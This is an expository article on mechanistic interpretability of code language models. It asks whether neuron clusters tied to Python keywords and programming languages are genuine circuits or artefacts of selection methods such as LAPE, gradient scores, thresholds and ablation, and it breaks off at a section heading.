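# Keyword Neuron Clusters in Code Models: Specialised Circuits or Artefacts of Extraction?

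## What is a keyword neuron cluster, and what would count as a genuine one?

A keyword neuron cluster is a small group of units inside a language model that become active together when the model processes a particular programming keyword, such as Python's `import`, or the piece of grammar that the keyword introduces. The main studies that report such groups date from November 2025 or later. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. It is unsettled whether the groups are something the model learned or a by-product of the way researchers looked for them. A program of three lines shows the difficulty:

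```python
# look for missing prices
for x in items:
    print(x)
```

The word `for` occurs twice, first as an English preposition in a comment, which Python ignores, and then on the next line, where it opens a loop. Suppose a unit in the model is strongly active at the second `for`. It may be responding to the loop, to the three letters, or to the start of a new line, where statement keywords usually stand. If it responds to the letters, it should be about as active at the `for` in the comment. We can't distinguish these possibilities from this program alone.

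### Inside the model

A language model takes in text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often words or parts of words. Token boundaries do not follow the grammar of the programming language. In OpenCoder-1.5B, a small open model for code, an indented `for` and a `for` at the left margin are different tokens because the indented one includes the space before it. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, compared the model's vectors for these two tokens and found them as unrelated as a random pair.

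The model carries one such vector, a list of numbers called the residual stream, for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block adds information from earlier tokens, then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block transforms what has gathered at that position and adds the result. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. Because attention reaches only backwards, it matters a good deal where in the text a researcher measures activity. Activity at the word `for` can depend only on the text up to and including that word, while activity at the end of the snippet can also depend on everything that follows it, including the colon and the loop body.

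The units in question sit in the MLP block. In OpenCoder, with input $r$, the block computes

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{gate}\,r) \odot (W_{up}\,r), \qquad m = W_{down}\,h.$$

The three $W$s are matrices that the model learns in training, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and SiLU is a nonlinear function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to near zero. The input and $m$ each have 2,240 entries, and $h$ has 6,144. Each entry of $h$ is the activation of one *hidden neuron*. Each entry of $m$ is an *output dimension*, a weighted sum of the activations of all 6,144 hidden neurons in the block. The block adds $m$ to the residual stream.

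Papers use the word "neuron" for both hidden neurons and output dimensions. *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) and *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) count output dimensions, while the calibrated study counts hidden neurons. The choice can greatly change the result. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for the units behind English subject–verb agreement and needed about a hundred times fewer hidden neurons than output dimensions. They conjecture that the nonlinearity encourages the network to align meanings with single hidden neurons because it acts on each one separately, and that nothing comparable holds for output dimensions. They tested English grammar rather than code, but their result is a reason to think a group of output dimensions is less likely than a group of hidden neurons to be something the model uses as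 a unit.

A loop, unlike a token, belongs to the grammar of the program. A parser turns source code into a syntax tree, whose nodes are the program's *constructs*. The line `for x in items:` and its body become a `For` node, with branches for the loop variable, the collection and the body. A comment containing the word `for` produces no node. The expression `[2 * x for x in items]` also contains `for`, but its node is a list comprehension. Researchers can therefore use the tree to decide which prompts contain a construct without consulting the model. Natural language rarely allows such a clear test.

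### Neurons with several meanings

One neuron may respond to many things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, describes a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. The usual explanation is *superposition*, which Elhage and colleagues developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A layer with $d$ neurons can store more than $d$ features if it gives them overlapping directions instead of one neuron each, and the features interfere little with each other so long as few are active at once. Neurons that respond to code show the same mixture. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system that splits the explanation of a neuron into parts, reports one neuron that responds to calculation, the symbol `#`, comments inside blocks of code, and the beginnings of lines. Such a neuron could appear on the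 list for almost any keyword that the prompts place on a new line.

Several researchers disputed the superposition account in the autumn of 2026. In October, Cammarata proposed as a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known cases. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) described neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron adds the name John for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel's author. inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part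 1* with measurements on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models can work with a smaller share of their neurons per token (21.5% against 37.9%), but the largest model needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

That argument is unresolved, but keyword clusters can be studied without settling it. The relevant problem, which the John neuron illustrates on either view, is that the inputs that make a neuron fire can be a poor guide to what it does.

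### Masks, clusters, circuits

Many studies apply a threshold to activations to get a *mask*, the list of neurons that count as active. Suppose four neurons have activations 0.7, −0.9, 0.2 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 on the absolute value puts the first two in the mask. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 adds the third, even though the model has not changed.

*Cluster* has two meanings in this literature. It can mean a group of neurons tied to one construct, for instance the neurons in the mask for `import`. It can also mean a group of constructs whose neuron sets overlap, as when the lists for `break` and `continue` have many members in common. The usual measure of overlap is *Jaccard similarity*, the number of members two sets share divided by the number in either:

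$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If one list is {3, 8, 15, 21} and the other is {8, 15, 40}, they share two of their five distinct neurons, so $J$ is 0.4.

Strictly, a *circuit* is a set of components that an intervention has shown to compute some behaviour together, but the word is also used more loosely. *CSP-Atlas* uses "universal circuits" for sets of units that stay active across contexts, without testing them by intervention. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses the word for the few nodes that remain after pruning, then tests those nodes by removing them.

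The standard intervention is *ablation*, which means replacing a component's activation with zero or its average to see what the model loses. For example, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". They sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an" and measured how far each ablation moved the model's next-token probabilities, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. Zeroing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. When they kept the six and another four that are important on a large share of all prompts, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median was 0.053. The same search also found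 groups more closely related to programming. Ablating one set of 32 neurons changes the model's top prediction after `class Solution(object` from `):` to `:`, which omits the closing parenthesis.

Removing six random neurons in that experiment provided a *null*, the result to expect if the claimed structure were absent. Without it, a divergence of 4.99 would be hard to interpret, since removing any six neurons might have produced a similar value.

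### Four explanations for the same list

Take a list of neurons that were active on fifty prompts containing `for` loops. At least four explanations could account for it.

If the neurons represent the construct, their activity should follow the syntax tree. They should be active on loops with any variable names, at any depth of indentation and with either token that spells the keyword, but inactive on the comment. Whether they should also be active on a list comprehension depends on whether the claim is about the loop statement or iteration in general, and a researcher has to say which before looking.

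The neurons may instead detect the token `for`, in which case they should also be active when it appears in a comment, a string or a variable name. Since the indented and unindented keywords are different tokens, a pure token detector could respond to indented loops and miss unindented ones, or the reverse.

It is harder to rule out that the neurons respond to some other feature that tends to accompany loops in the prompts, such as a call to `range`, an indented body or a certain snippet length. They would then also be active in code that has the feature but no loop, and less active in loops that lack it. Comparing loops with comments does not settle this, because the comment prompts may lack the feature too. Wilam's calibrated study tried to match such features between its two sets of prompts but missed its own target for eight compound statements, including `for`.

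Finally, the analysis might return such a list from any data. In the best-known example, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found, using the standard analysis of the time, that parts of its brain predicted the emotional content. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result from a language model with random weights. Given 300 sentences from film reviews, the model had internal activity that correlated with whether a review was favourable, and a simple classifier trained on that activity scored above chance. Correcting for the number of correlations tested would remove the weak ones. Effects that are well above chance but no stronger than in a randomised network are a harder problem. If keyword clusters are of this kind, an untrained model, or prompts with shuffled labels, should produce equally tidy ones.

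More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A neuron can respond partly to the token and partly to the loop, and a poorly chosen threshold can then make the response to the loop look stronger than it is.

### The tests that follow

To separate the construct from its token, a researcher needs both varied loops and prompts where `for` has some other role. Averaging a neuron's activation over the loops keeps what they have in common, and subtracting its average over the other prompts removes the token's share. If a neuron averages 1.8 on loops and 1.5 on comments and strings, the remaining 0.3 can reflect the word's role, along with anything else that accompanies loops and that the researcher failed to match across the prompts. Whether 0.3 is large depends on how widely the neuron's activation varies on ordinary code, so Wilam divides the difference by that spread in the calibrated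 study.

The result also has to exceed a null that fits the claim. Shuffling the labels "loop" and "comment" shows what the calculation gives when the labels are unrelated to the activations. Repeating the analysis on a network with random weights shows how much of the result comes from the prompts and the architecture without any training. These checks can be done with few repetitions. With $B$ random repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so twenty are enough to get below 0.05.

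A null can be too easy to beat if it doesn't account for how the group was chosen. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam reported that nine Rust keywords and trait names had neuron sets with a Jaccard similarity of 0.535, against 0.112 for random groups of the same size. But a clustering of the same data had suggested those nine, and clustering algorithms pick out tight groups. A stricter null would be the tightest group found by running the same clustering on data without the structure being tested.

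The next test is to ablate the neurons. If the model uses them for loops, ablating them should make its predictions on loops worse. The damage should be greater than from ablating a random set of the same size, and greater than the damage to predictions on prompts that contain the token but no loop. Finding no damage is weaker evidence against a cluster than it seems, because neurons can compensate for one another. Shilov and colleagues found that ablating any one neuron in the "an" group hardly changed the predictions they measured, but ablating all six severely damaged them. Setting activations to zero can also put the network in a state it never normally enters, so some of the damage may come from the intervention itself. Replacing activations with their averages is less disruptive.

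A group should also recur under new prompts, in other models, and when the researcher changes the search method or its settings. Neuron 4,011 in one network has no natural counterpart in another, so recurrence across models means that the same constructs have a group, or that the same constructs share one. Changing the search method can alter the result more than changing the task does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of attention heads and whole MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. Two search methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks gave 0.56.

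A group can pass some of these tests and fail others, so "genuine" has degrees. A difference from the bare token that survives a good null shows that the model's activity distinguishes loops from other uses of the word. Testing whether the model uses that distinction requires removing the neurons, and testing whether the list describes more than one batch of prompts requires checking that the same neurons recur. Li and Subramani found that circuits could pass one test and do poorly on another, on tasks such as addition and multiple-choice science questions. In their circuits of heads and blocks, the components that recurred in at least half the examples of a task made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit under one search method and 78.4% under the other. Yet ablating a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's,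 depending on the method. With hidden neurons, ablating a task's own neurons harmed performance far more than ablating another task's, but the recurring neurons covered only about 4% of each example's circuit. None of the six tasks involved code, but if keyword clusters behave the same way, a list of neurons could matter to the model's handling of `for` loops and still leave out most of what it uses on any particular loop.

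## How do researchers select neurons for a programming language?

Researchers looked for neurons tied to whole languages, first natural languages such as French or Chinese and later programming languages such as Python or Go, before they looked for neurons tied to keywords such as `import`. Whole languages are easier to study because the language of a file is rarely in doubt and examples are plentiful. The methods are also simple enough to show how much the result depends on the researcher's settings.

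### Early work with probes

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) selected neurons by *sparse probing*. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about the input from a model's activations, and a sparse probe uses at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, they looked for the one hidden neuron that best separates, say, Go files from other files. They covered nine programming and markup languages in seven models from Pythia, an open family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found one neuron that was active on the word `return` in Go code but not in other languages.

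The probes used activations averaged over a stretch of text. A neuron that is active only on French nouns raises the average for French, so the probes can't distinguish it from a neuron for French in general. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also recorded the activation at every token. Many of the code neurons were inactive inside comments, so "Go file" only roughly described what activates them. Ablating the best neuron for French raised prediction error on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. Researchers therefore probably need a set of neurons rather than one in a large model.

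Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models*, probed instead for kinds of Java token, such as keyword, identifier or string. They added a control in which every distinct token received a random label. A probe on CodeBERT, a small code model, reached 99% accuracy on the real labels and 77% on the random ones, because tokens like `=` occur in both the training and the test data and the probe could memorise their labels. After they removed such tokens, accuracy fell to 86% on the real labels and 15% on the random ones, which is about what guessing among six classes would give. They could also discard more than 95% of the neurons with little loss of accuracy, and several different subsets did about as well as the full set, so a list of neurons that predicts keywords well may be one of many.

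### Entropy of firing rates

*Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced *language activation probability entropy* (LAPE), a method that needs no classifier. Several later studies adopted it, including the first of the two main studies of programming languages. LAPE has four steps.

First, run the model on a large sample of each language and record how often each hidden neuron fires. For neuron $j$ and language $k$, in the notation of the previous section, the firing rate is

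$$p_j^k = P\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{gate}\,r)_j > 0 \;\big|\; \text{language } k\big).$$

Only the sign of the gate matters. A neuron can therefore fire on a token while adding almost nothing to the residual stream.

Second, divide each rate by the neuron's total over all languages, so that its shares $q_j^k$ add up to 1. Third, compute the entropy of those shares:

$$\mathrm{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k q_j^k \ln q_j^k.$$

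The entropy is zero for a neuron that fires on only one language, and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages, for a neuron that fires equally often on all of them. Fourth, researchers keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They assign each of these neurons to every language on which its firing rate exceeds a threshold, by default the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model.

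Here are two invented neurons and three languages:

| | Python | Java | Go | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A, firing rate | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | |
| Neuron A, share | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Neuron B, firing rate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | |
| Neuron B, share | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 1.08 |

The maximum entropy for three languages is 1.10, so B fires at nearly the same rate on all three. LAPE ranks A above B, although B fires more often on Python. With a threshold of 0.55, A would go on Python's list alone, while B would go on all three lists if its entropy were low enough for it to be selected. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also notes that a neuron the method identifies as "specific" may belong to several languages.

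The threshold is used because entropy ignores how active a neuron is overall. A neuron with rates of 0.008, 0.001 and 0.001 has the same entropy as A but is nearly always silent. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the threshold for this reason, but takes the lowest 5% of neurons instead of the lowest 1%.

Interventions support the method well for natural languages. Tang and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 70B questions in Chinese and had GPT-4 grade the answers out of ten. The average was 4.30 for the intact model, 4.18 with randomly chosen neurons set to zero, and 2.46 with the Chinese neurons set to zero. Raising the activation of the Indonesian neurons to its usual level increased the share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian from 40% to 99%. Related languages were harder to separate. Setting the French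 neurons to zero lowered the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29, nearly as far as setting the Spanish ones to zero did (2.01).

### Eleven programming languages

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, applied LAPE to CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They covered C, C++, C#, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust, with English Wikipedia as a twelfth language. The standard rule produced lists of very different lengths, which made languages hard to compare, so they selected the same number of neurons for each, about 400. They then set the neurons in each list to zero and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text.

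In Llama 3.1, removing a language's neurons usually hurt performance on that language more than on the others, and the gap generally widened as researchers removed more neurons. The gap stayed small for Java and C#, and to some extent for C++ and HTML. In CodeLlama, the effects were weak for every programming language, and only for English did removing the language's own neurons clearly hurt performance on it most. When researchers removed more than 12,500 neurons, performance sometimes fell more on other languages than on the target language.

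Their explanation for Java and C# is that these languages share too much with the rest. They measured how closely the model's internal vectors matched across versions of 581 pieces of code in seven languages. C# matched the other languages best overall, with Java and the other C-family languages only slightly behind. Neurons active on C# are therefore likely to be useful for related languages too.

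The formula for LAPE makes this outcome more likely. A neuron that fires equally often on $m$ languages and never on the rest has an entropy of $\ln m$. One that responds equally to a feature common to C, C++, C# and Java scores 1.39, so neurons that fire on only one unusual language are selected ahead of it. The score also depends on which languages the researcher includes. A neuron that fires equally on Java and C# and on nothing else scores 0.69 when both are in the sample. Without C#, it scores zero and counts as perfectly specific to Java, though the model is the same. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is relative in this way.

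Kargaran and colleagues found most of the selected neurons in the lowest five of the 32 layers, with a second, smaller group in layers 18 to 22. Neurons selected for only one programming language were mostly in layers 29 to 31, where the model turns its internal state into output tokens. The pattern resembles that of LLaMA-2 70B, where Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 language neurons in the second layer and only about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47. In BLOOM, however, they found no language neurons in the first four layers and a steady rise towards the last.

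### Adding the gradient

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, also tried LAPE on Llama-3.1-8B and got poor results. They removed each language's neurons and had the model write programs. Removing the Python neurons reduced the Python score by 7.7% but the JavaScript score by 36.4%. Removing the Java neurons raised the Java score slightly.

Their alternative, the *Programming Language Specialization* (PLS) score, takes into account how much a neuron matters to the model's predictions. Let $\mathcal{L}(s)$ be the model's loss on a code sample $s$, which is large when the model gives low probability to the tokens that actually come next. For a neuron $n$ with activation $a_n(s)$, the score for language $L$ is an average over $N$ samples $s_1, \dots, s_N$ in that language:

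$$\mathrm{PLS}_L(n) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,a_n(s_i)\; g_n(s_i)\,\big|, \qquad g_n(s) = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(s)}{\partial a_n(s)}.$$

The second factor, the gradient $g_n$, is how fast the loss changes when the activation changes slightly. A neuron with activation 2 and gradient 0.1 scores 0.2, while one with activation 0.5 and gradient 2 scores 1.0, so a less active neuron can score higher. The product is a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the activation were set to zero.

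Yin and colleagues select neurons in three steps. They discard neurons whose score is below a threshold in every language, then keep those whose highest score is at least 1.5 times their second highest. Finally, they rank neurons by their highest score and take the top 1%. They count units in attention blocks as well as MLP blocks, which gives about 1.5 million in Llama-3.1-8B, although the model has only 458,752 hidden neurons in its MLP blocks. In Llama, they find 4,656 neurons for Python and 315 for Go, and they attribute the difference to Python producing stronger activations.

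To test the lists, they set the neurons on each one to zero and ran HumanEval-X, a set of programming problems available in several languages. The score (pass@3) is the percentage of problems for which at least one of the model's three attempts passed all the tests. They repeated this with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows each language's score before and after its own neurons were set to zero.

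| Model | Language | Neurons removed | Intact | PLS set removed | Random set removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | C++ | 2,290 | 47.56 | 6.71 | 31.10 |
| | Java | 1,008 | 49.39 | 27.44 | 51.22 |
| | Python | 4,656 | 46.34 | 7.93 | 37.80 |
| | Go | 315 | 34.76 | 4.27 | 32.93 |
| | JavaScript | 1,148 | 40.85 | 23.17 | 40.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | C++ | 1,931 | 79.27 | 40.24 | 73.17 |
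| | Java | 1,809 | 76.83 | 40.24 | 71.95 |
| | Python | 9,400 | 76.83 | 43.90 | 54.88 |
| | Go | 6,110 | 71.34 | 4.27 | 57.98 |
| | JavaScript | 1,463 | 98.17 | 79.87 | 94.51 |

Removing the selected neurons did more damage than removing the random ones in all ten cases. If both kinds of removal were equally harmful and the cases were independent, this would happen about one time in a thousand. The size of the difference in any single case is less certain, because Yin and colleagues report only one random result per set, and random results vary a lot. In Llama, removing 2,290 random neurons cut the JavaScript score from 40.85 to 25.00, but removing 4,656 random neurons cut it only to 37.20.

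The best evidence that neurons are specific to one language is how removing them affects other languages. Removing Llama's 315 Go neurons nearly eliminated its Go performance, left Java unchanged and barely affected Python, though C++ fell from 47.56 to 38.41. Llama's Python neurons are much less specific, since removing them lowered JavaScript from 40.85 to 9.15. In Qwen, removing the Python neurons left JavaScript almost unchanged. The selection rule allows this overlap because a neuron can qualify for Python even if its JavaScript score is two-thirds as high as its Python score.

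PLS clearly beat LAPE on this test. For Go, removing the PLS neurons reduced the score by 87.7%, while removing LAPE's list, which was four times as long, reduced it by only 2.6%. But the test favours PLS, because it sets neurons to zero and PLS ranks neurons by the estimated damage from doing so. Random neurons are also a weak comparison for neurons chosen for their importance, since most of them probably matter little to any language. Equally important neurons from another language's list would be a stricter comparison, which the results for other languages partly provide.

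It is unclear why LAPE failed here when it worked for most languages in the same model in Kargaran and colleagues' study. The two studies used different sets of languages, different definitions of a neuron and different evaluations. A small rise in perplexity does not necessarily change whether a program passes its tests, and pass rates over three attempts are noisy.

Using gradients doesn't settle which neurons belong to a language either. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real* (2026) selected neurons for English and Chinese in 17 models by activation times gradient. In every model, removing the neurons selected for one language hurt that language more than the other. But which language had separable neurons, and how cleanly they separated, changed when the researchers used a different measure of importance. Most models still had some locatable language-specific structure.

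Yin and colleagues also used their lists to guide further training. They updated only the weight matrices containing a language's selected neurons and compared the result with LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices. The model solved 36% of Python problems before training on Python, 46% after training with their method and 42% after training with LoRA. For JavaScript, LoRA did better, with 52% against 44%. Performance on the languages not being trained fell by an average of 2.6% with their method and 7.0% with LoRA. This is weak evidence about the neurons, because a weight matrix contains thousands of them and the team did not compare their choice with randomly chosen matrices.

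### What a fixed share guarantees

A rule that keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy would select neurons even in a model where none distinguishes between languages. With twelve languages, every entropy in such a model would be close to the maximum of 2.48, but sampling noise would make some slightly lower than others. If the model had as many hidden neurons as Llama 3.1, the rule would return about 4,600 of them. The activity threshold would not prevent this, because neurons that fire often on everything pass it.

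So the number of neurons found is not evidence for or against the existence of language neurons. Tang and colleagues report about 23,000 in LLaMA-2 70B, which is simply 1% of the model's 2.29 million neurons. Kargaran and colleagues selected 400 neurons for each language, including Java and C#, and only ablation revealed that the lists for those two were not very specific.

| Study | What fixes the number of neurons | Comparison with chance |
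|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | The researcher chooses $k$ | Random baselines for the probes |
| Sharma and colleagues | The researcher chooses the top $k$ by probe weight | Random labels for tokens |
| Tang and colleagues | Lowest 1% by entropy | Ablation of random neurons |
| Kargaran and colleagues | Equal number per language | None reported |
| Yin and colleagues | Top 1%, after the 1.5 ratio test | Ablation of equally many random neurons |

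Of these rules, only the 1.5 ratio could return an empty list, because each neuron passes or fails it independently of the others. Selecting a fixed number of neurons does no harm if those neurons can fail a later test. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect false statements, sparse probes always returned some, but these predicted poorly. The probe needed about 1,000 neurons to reach 90% accuracy, so they concluded that the model had no dedicated falsehood neuron. The equal lists of Kargaran and colleagues also have an advantage, because each language's 400 neurons serve as a size-matched comparison for the others. This comparison shows whether the Python neurons matter more to Python than the Ruby neurons do, but not whether either set matters more than 400 neurons picked at random.

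Newer methods still select a fixed share of neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaces LAPE's count of how often a neuron is active with a comparison of how strongly it responds to each language. This keeps information that LAPE discards, but the cut-off is still a percentile.

### From languages to keywords

A neuron can be specific to Python without being specific to any Python keyword. It may be active on nearly every token of Python code, including `import`, `for` and `def`. A study that uses only Python prompts could then put it on the lists for all three keywords, and the lists would overlap for a reason unrelated to grammar. The neuron might also respond to a narrower feature that isn't a keyword, such as indentation or a naming style. Arora and colleagues suggest that language neurons in a multilingual word task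 may each handle one part of a language, such as producing words of a certain part of speech.

LAPE tends to exclude keyword neurons. In Llama 3.1, a neuron has to fire on more than 55% of the tokens in at least one language to pass the activity threshold. A neuron that fired only on `import` would fall far short, because `import` makes up a tiny share of the tokens in ordinary Python. A keyword neuron could pass only if its activation were slightly positive on most tokens and strongly positive on the keyword, and LAPE would not distinguish the weak activations from the strong ones.

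It is also hard to select neurons for keywords that several languages share. The keyword `for` opens a loop in all five languages that Yin and colleagues studied, so a neuron that represented loops in general would score similarly in each and fail the ratio test. They raise the same objection to LAPE, which would treat such a neuron as belonging to no language. If loop neurons exist, they may be among the 12,087 units in Llama that scored highly for every language. Removing those units reduced the score to zero in all five languages, but removing the same number of random units cut scores by 54% to 77%. Because an ablation on that scale disables the model's programming ability altogether, it can't show whether any of those units represent loops.

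## How are clusters for individual Python keywords extracted?

Selecting neurons for a keyword takes more control over the prompts than selecting them for a language, because an ordinary Python file contains many keywords. Wilam's *CSP-Atlas* (May 2026) therefore uses generated prompts. It covers 43 Python constructs and 63 builtins, which are the functions, types and exceptions that Python provides without an import, such as `print`, `int` and `ValueError`. Wilam concluded that the model has dedicated circuitry for every construct tested, with "circuitry" loosely meaning units that are active together. More surprisingly, Wilam also claims that six statements with unrelated purposes, including `import` and `break`, activate overlapping sets of units.

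The model is an 8-layer transformer that OpenAI trained on Python while forcing most of its weights to zero. OpenAI's page for the weights, *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, lists 0.4 billion parameters and links the model to earlier results on bracket counting and variable binding.

The model suits this kind of study better than an ordinary one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* explains that the model's designers generally keep only the largest quarter of the values at each point in the network and set the rest to exactly zero. If the released model follows that rule, about 512 of the 2,048 output dimensions in a layer are nonzero at any token. A list of active dimensions then reflects the model's existing division between zero and nonzero values, whereas a threshold in an ordinary model divides a continuous range. Wilam gives this as the reason for using thresholds.

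The objection to counting output dimensions is also weaker here because the weights are sparse. Each hidden neuron writes to only a few output dimensions, so each dimension probably combines far fewer hidden neurons than in an ordinary model.

### From prompts to a universal mask

Each prompt contains one construct and one builtin. For the pair `for` and `range`, a program writes short pieces of valid Python in which a `for` loop runs over a `range`, such as this invented one:

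```python
def total_dose():
    for patient in range(12):
        dose = patient
```

The snippets for a pair vary in three ways. Their variable names come from five fields (finance, biology, gaming, physics and e-commerce). About 40% place the construct at the top level of the program, 30% inside a function and 30% inside a method of a class. Some also have unrelated code before or after the construct. Wilam discarded snippets to which the model assigned very low probability and kept the best 50 for each pair. With 1,276 pairs, this gives 63,800 prompts.

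The paper and the released data both give 1,276 pairs, but Wilam wrongly describes these as the full product of 43 constructs and 63 builtins, which would be 2,709. The study covers 47% of the possible pairs, and Wilam doesn't explain which are missing or why. On average, a construct appears with about 30 builtins rather than 63, and a builtin with about 20 constructs rather than 43. This matters for the intersection step below, since a dimension that has to be active in fewer contexts is more likely to pass.

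Wilam runs each prompt through the model once, without generating text, and records the output dimensions of all eight layers at the last token only, because that token can draw on everything before it. Some snippets end in unrelated code, so the last token may be several lines after the keyword. In the later calibrated study, Wilam records the outputs at the construct's first token instead.

Three operations then turn the activations into one list per construct. Write $a_j(s)$ for the activation of dimension $j$ on prompt $s$, and take the 50 prompts that pair construct $c$ with builtin $b$. The first operation is a threshold: dimension $j$ is active on a prompt if $|a_j(s)| > \varepsilon$. The second is a consistency filter, which keeps a dimension only if it is active on at least a share $C$ of the 50 prompts. The result is a mask for the pair:

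$$M_{c,b} = \{\, j : |a_j(s)| > \varepsilon \ \text{ on at least a share } C \text{ of the 50 prompts} \,\}.$$

The third operation is an intersection. A dimension enters the universal mask of the construct only if it is in the mask for every builtin that the construct appears with:

$$A_c = \bigcap_b M_{c,b}.$$

The intersection should remove dimensions that respond to `range` or `list` and leave those that respond to the loop. For a builtin, the procedure is the same with the roles reversed. The universal mask of `print` contains the dimensions that are active with every construct paired with `print`, such as a loop or a function definition.

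### Checker prompts

To test whether the dimensions in a universal mask respond only to the keyword, Wilam wrote checker prompts, which are valid Python programs that contain the keyword token but not the construct. They come in five categories:

| Where the word appears | Example for `break` |
|---|---|
| In a string | `msg = "for break results"` |
| In a comment | `x = 42 # break` |
| Inside a longer name | `breakdown_count = 5` |
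| As a dictionary key | `{"break": True}` |
| In a printed string | `print("break time")` |

Each prompt must pass three automatic checks: it must parse as valid Python, its syntax tree must lack the construct, and its tokens must include the keyword token. The third check matters most for longer names such as `breakdown_count`, which is useful only if the tokenizer splits off `break` as a separate token.

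This test is possible only for items with a distinctive word. Of the constructs, 24 have one, while Wilam classes 19 as having none, including assignments, function calls, comparisons and list comprehensions. 34 builtins are also testable, for a total of 58 items with about 50 checker prompts each.

The same threshold and consistency filter turn an item's checker prompts into a checker mask, $B_c$. Comparing it with the universal mask sorts the dimensions into three sets. The concept-only set, $A_c \setminus B_c$, contains those in the universal mask but not in the checker mask. The shared dimensions are in both, and the token-only dimensions are in the checker mask alone. The *concept fraction* is the share of the universal mask that is concept-only:

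$$\text{concept fraction} = \frac{|A_c \setminus B_c|}{|A_c|}.$$

### A worked example

The table shows an invented layer with ten output dimensions. It lists typical activations on `for` loops in three contexts and on checker prompts that contain the word `for` but no loop.

| Dimension | Loop over a `list` | Loop over a `range` | Loop over a `dict` | Checker prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0 |
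| 2 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With $\varepsilon$ set to 0.5, the mask for `list` is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, the mask for `range` is {1, 2, 3, 4, 6}, and the mask for `dict` is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. Their intersection, {1, 2, 3, 4}, is the universal mask. It excludes dimension 5, which is inactive for `range`, and dimension 6, which is active only for `range`. The checker mask is {3, 4, 8}. Removing its dimensions from the universal mask leaves 1 and 2 as the concept-only set, so the concept fraction is 2/4, or 50%.

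Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 adds dimensions 7 and 9 to the universal mask, which grows to six members, and changes the checker mask to {2, 3, 4, 7, 8}. Dimension 2 is no longer concept-only, because its weak response to the bare word now counts. The concept-only set becomes {1, 9}, and the fraction falls to 2/6, or 33%.

The consistency filter can also change the fraction. Suppose dimension 4 passes the earlier threshold of 0.5 on only 35 of the 50 `dict` prompts (70%). A filter of $C$ = 80% then removes it from the `dict` mask and therefore from the universal mask. The concept fraction rises from 2/4 to 2/3, although no dimension has become more selective for loops.

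### What the percentages count

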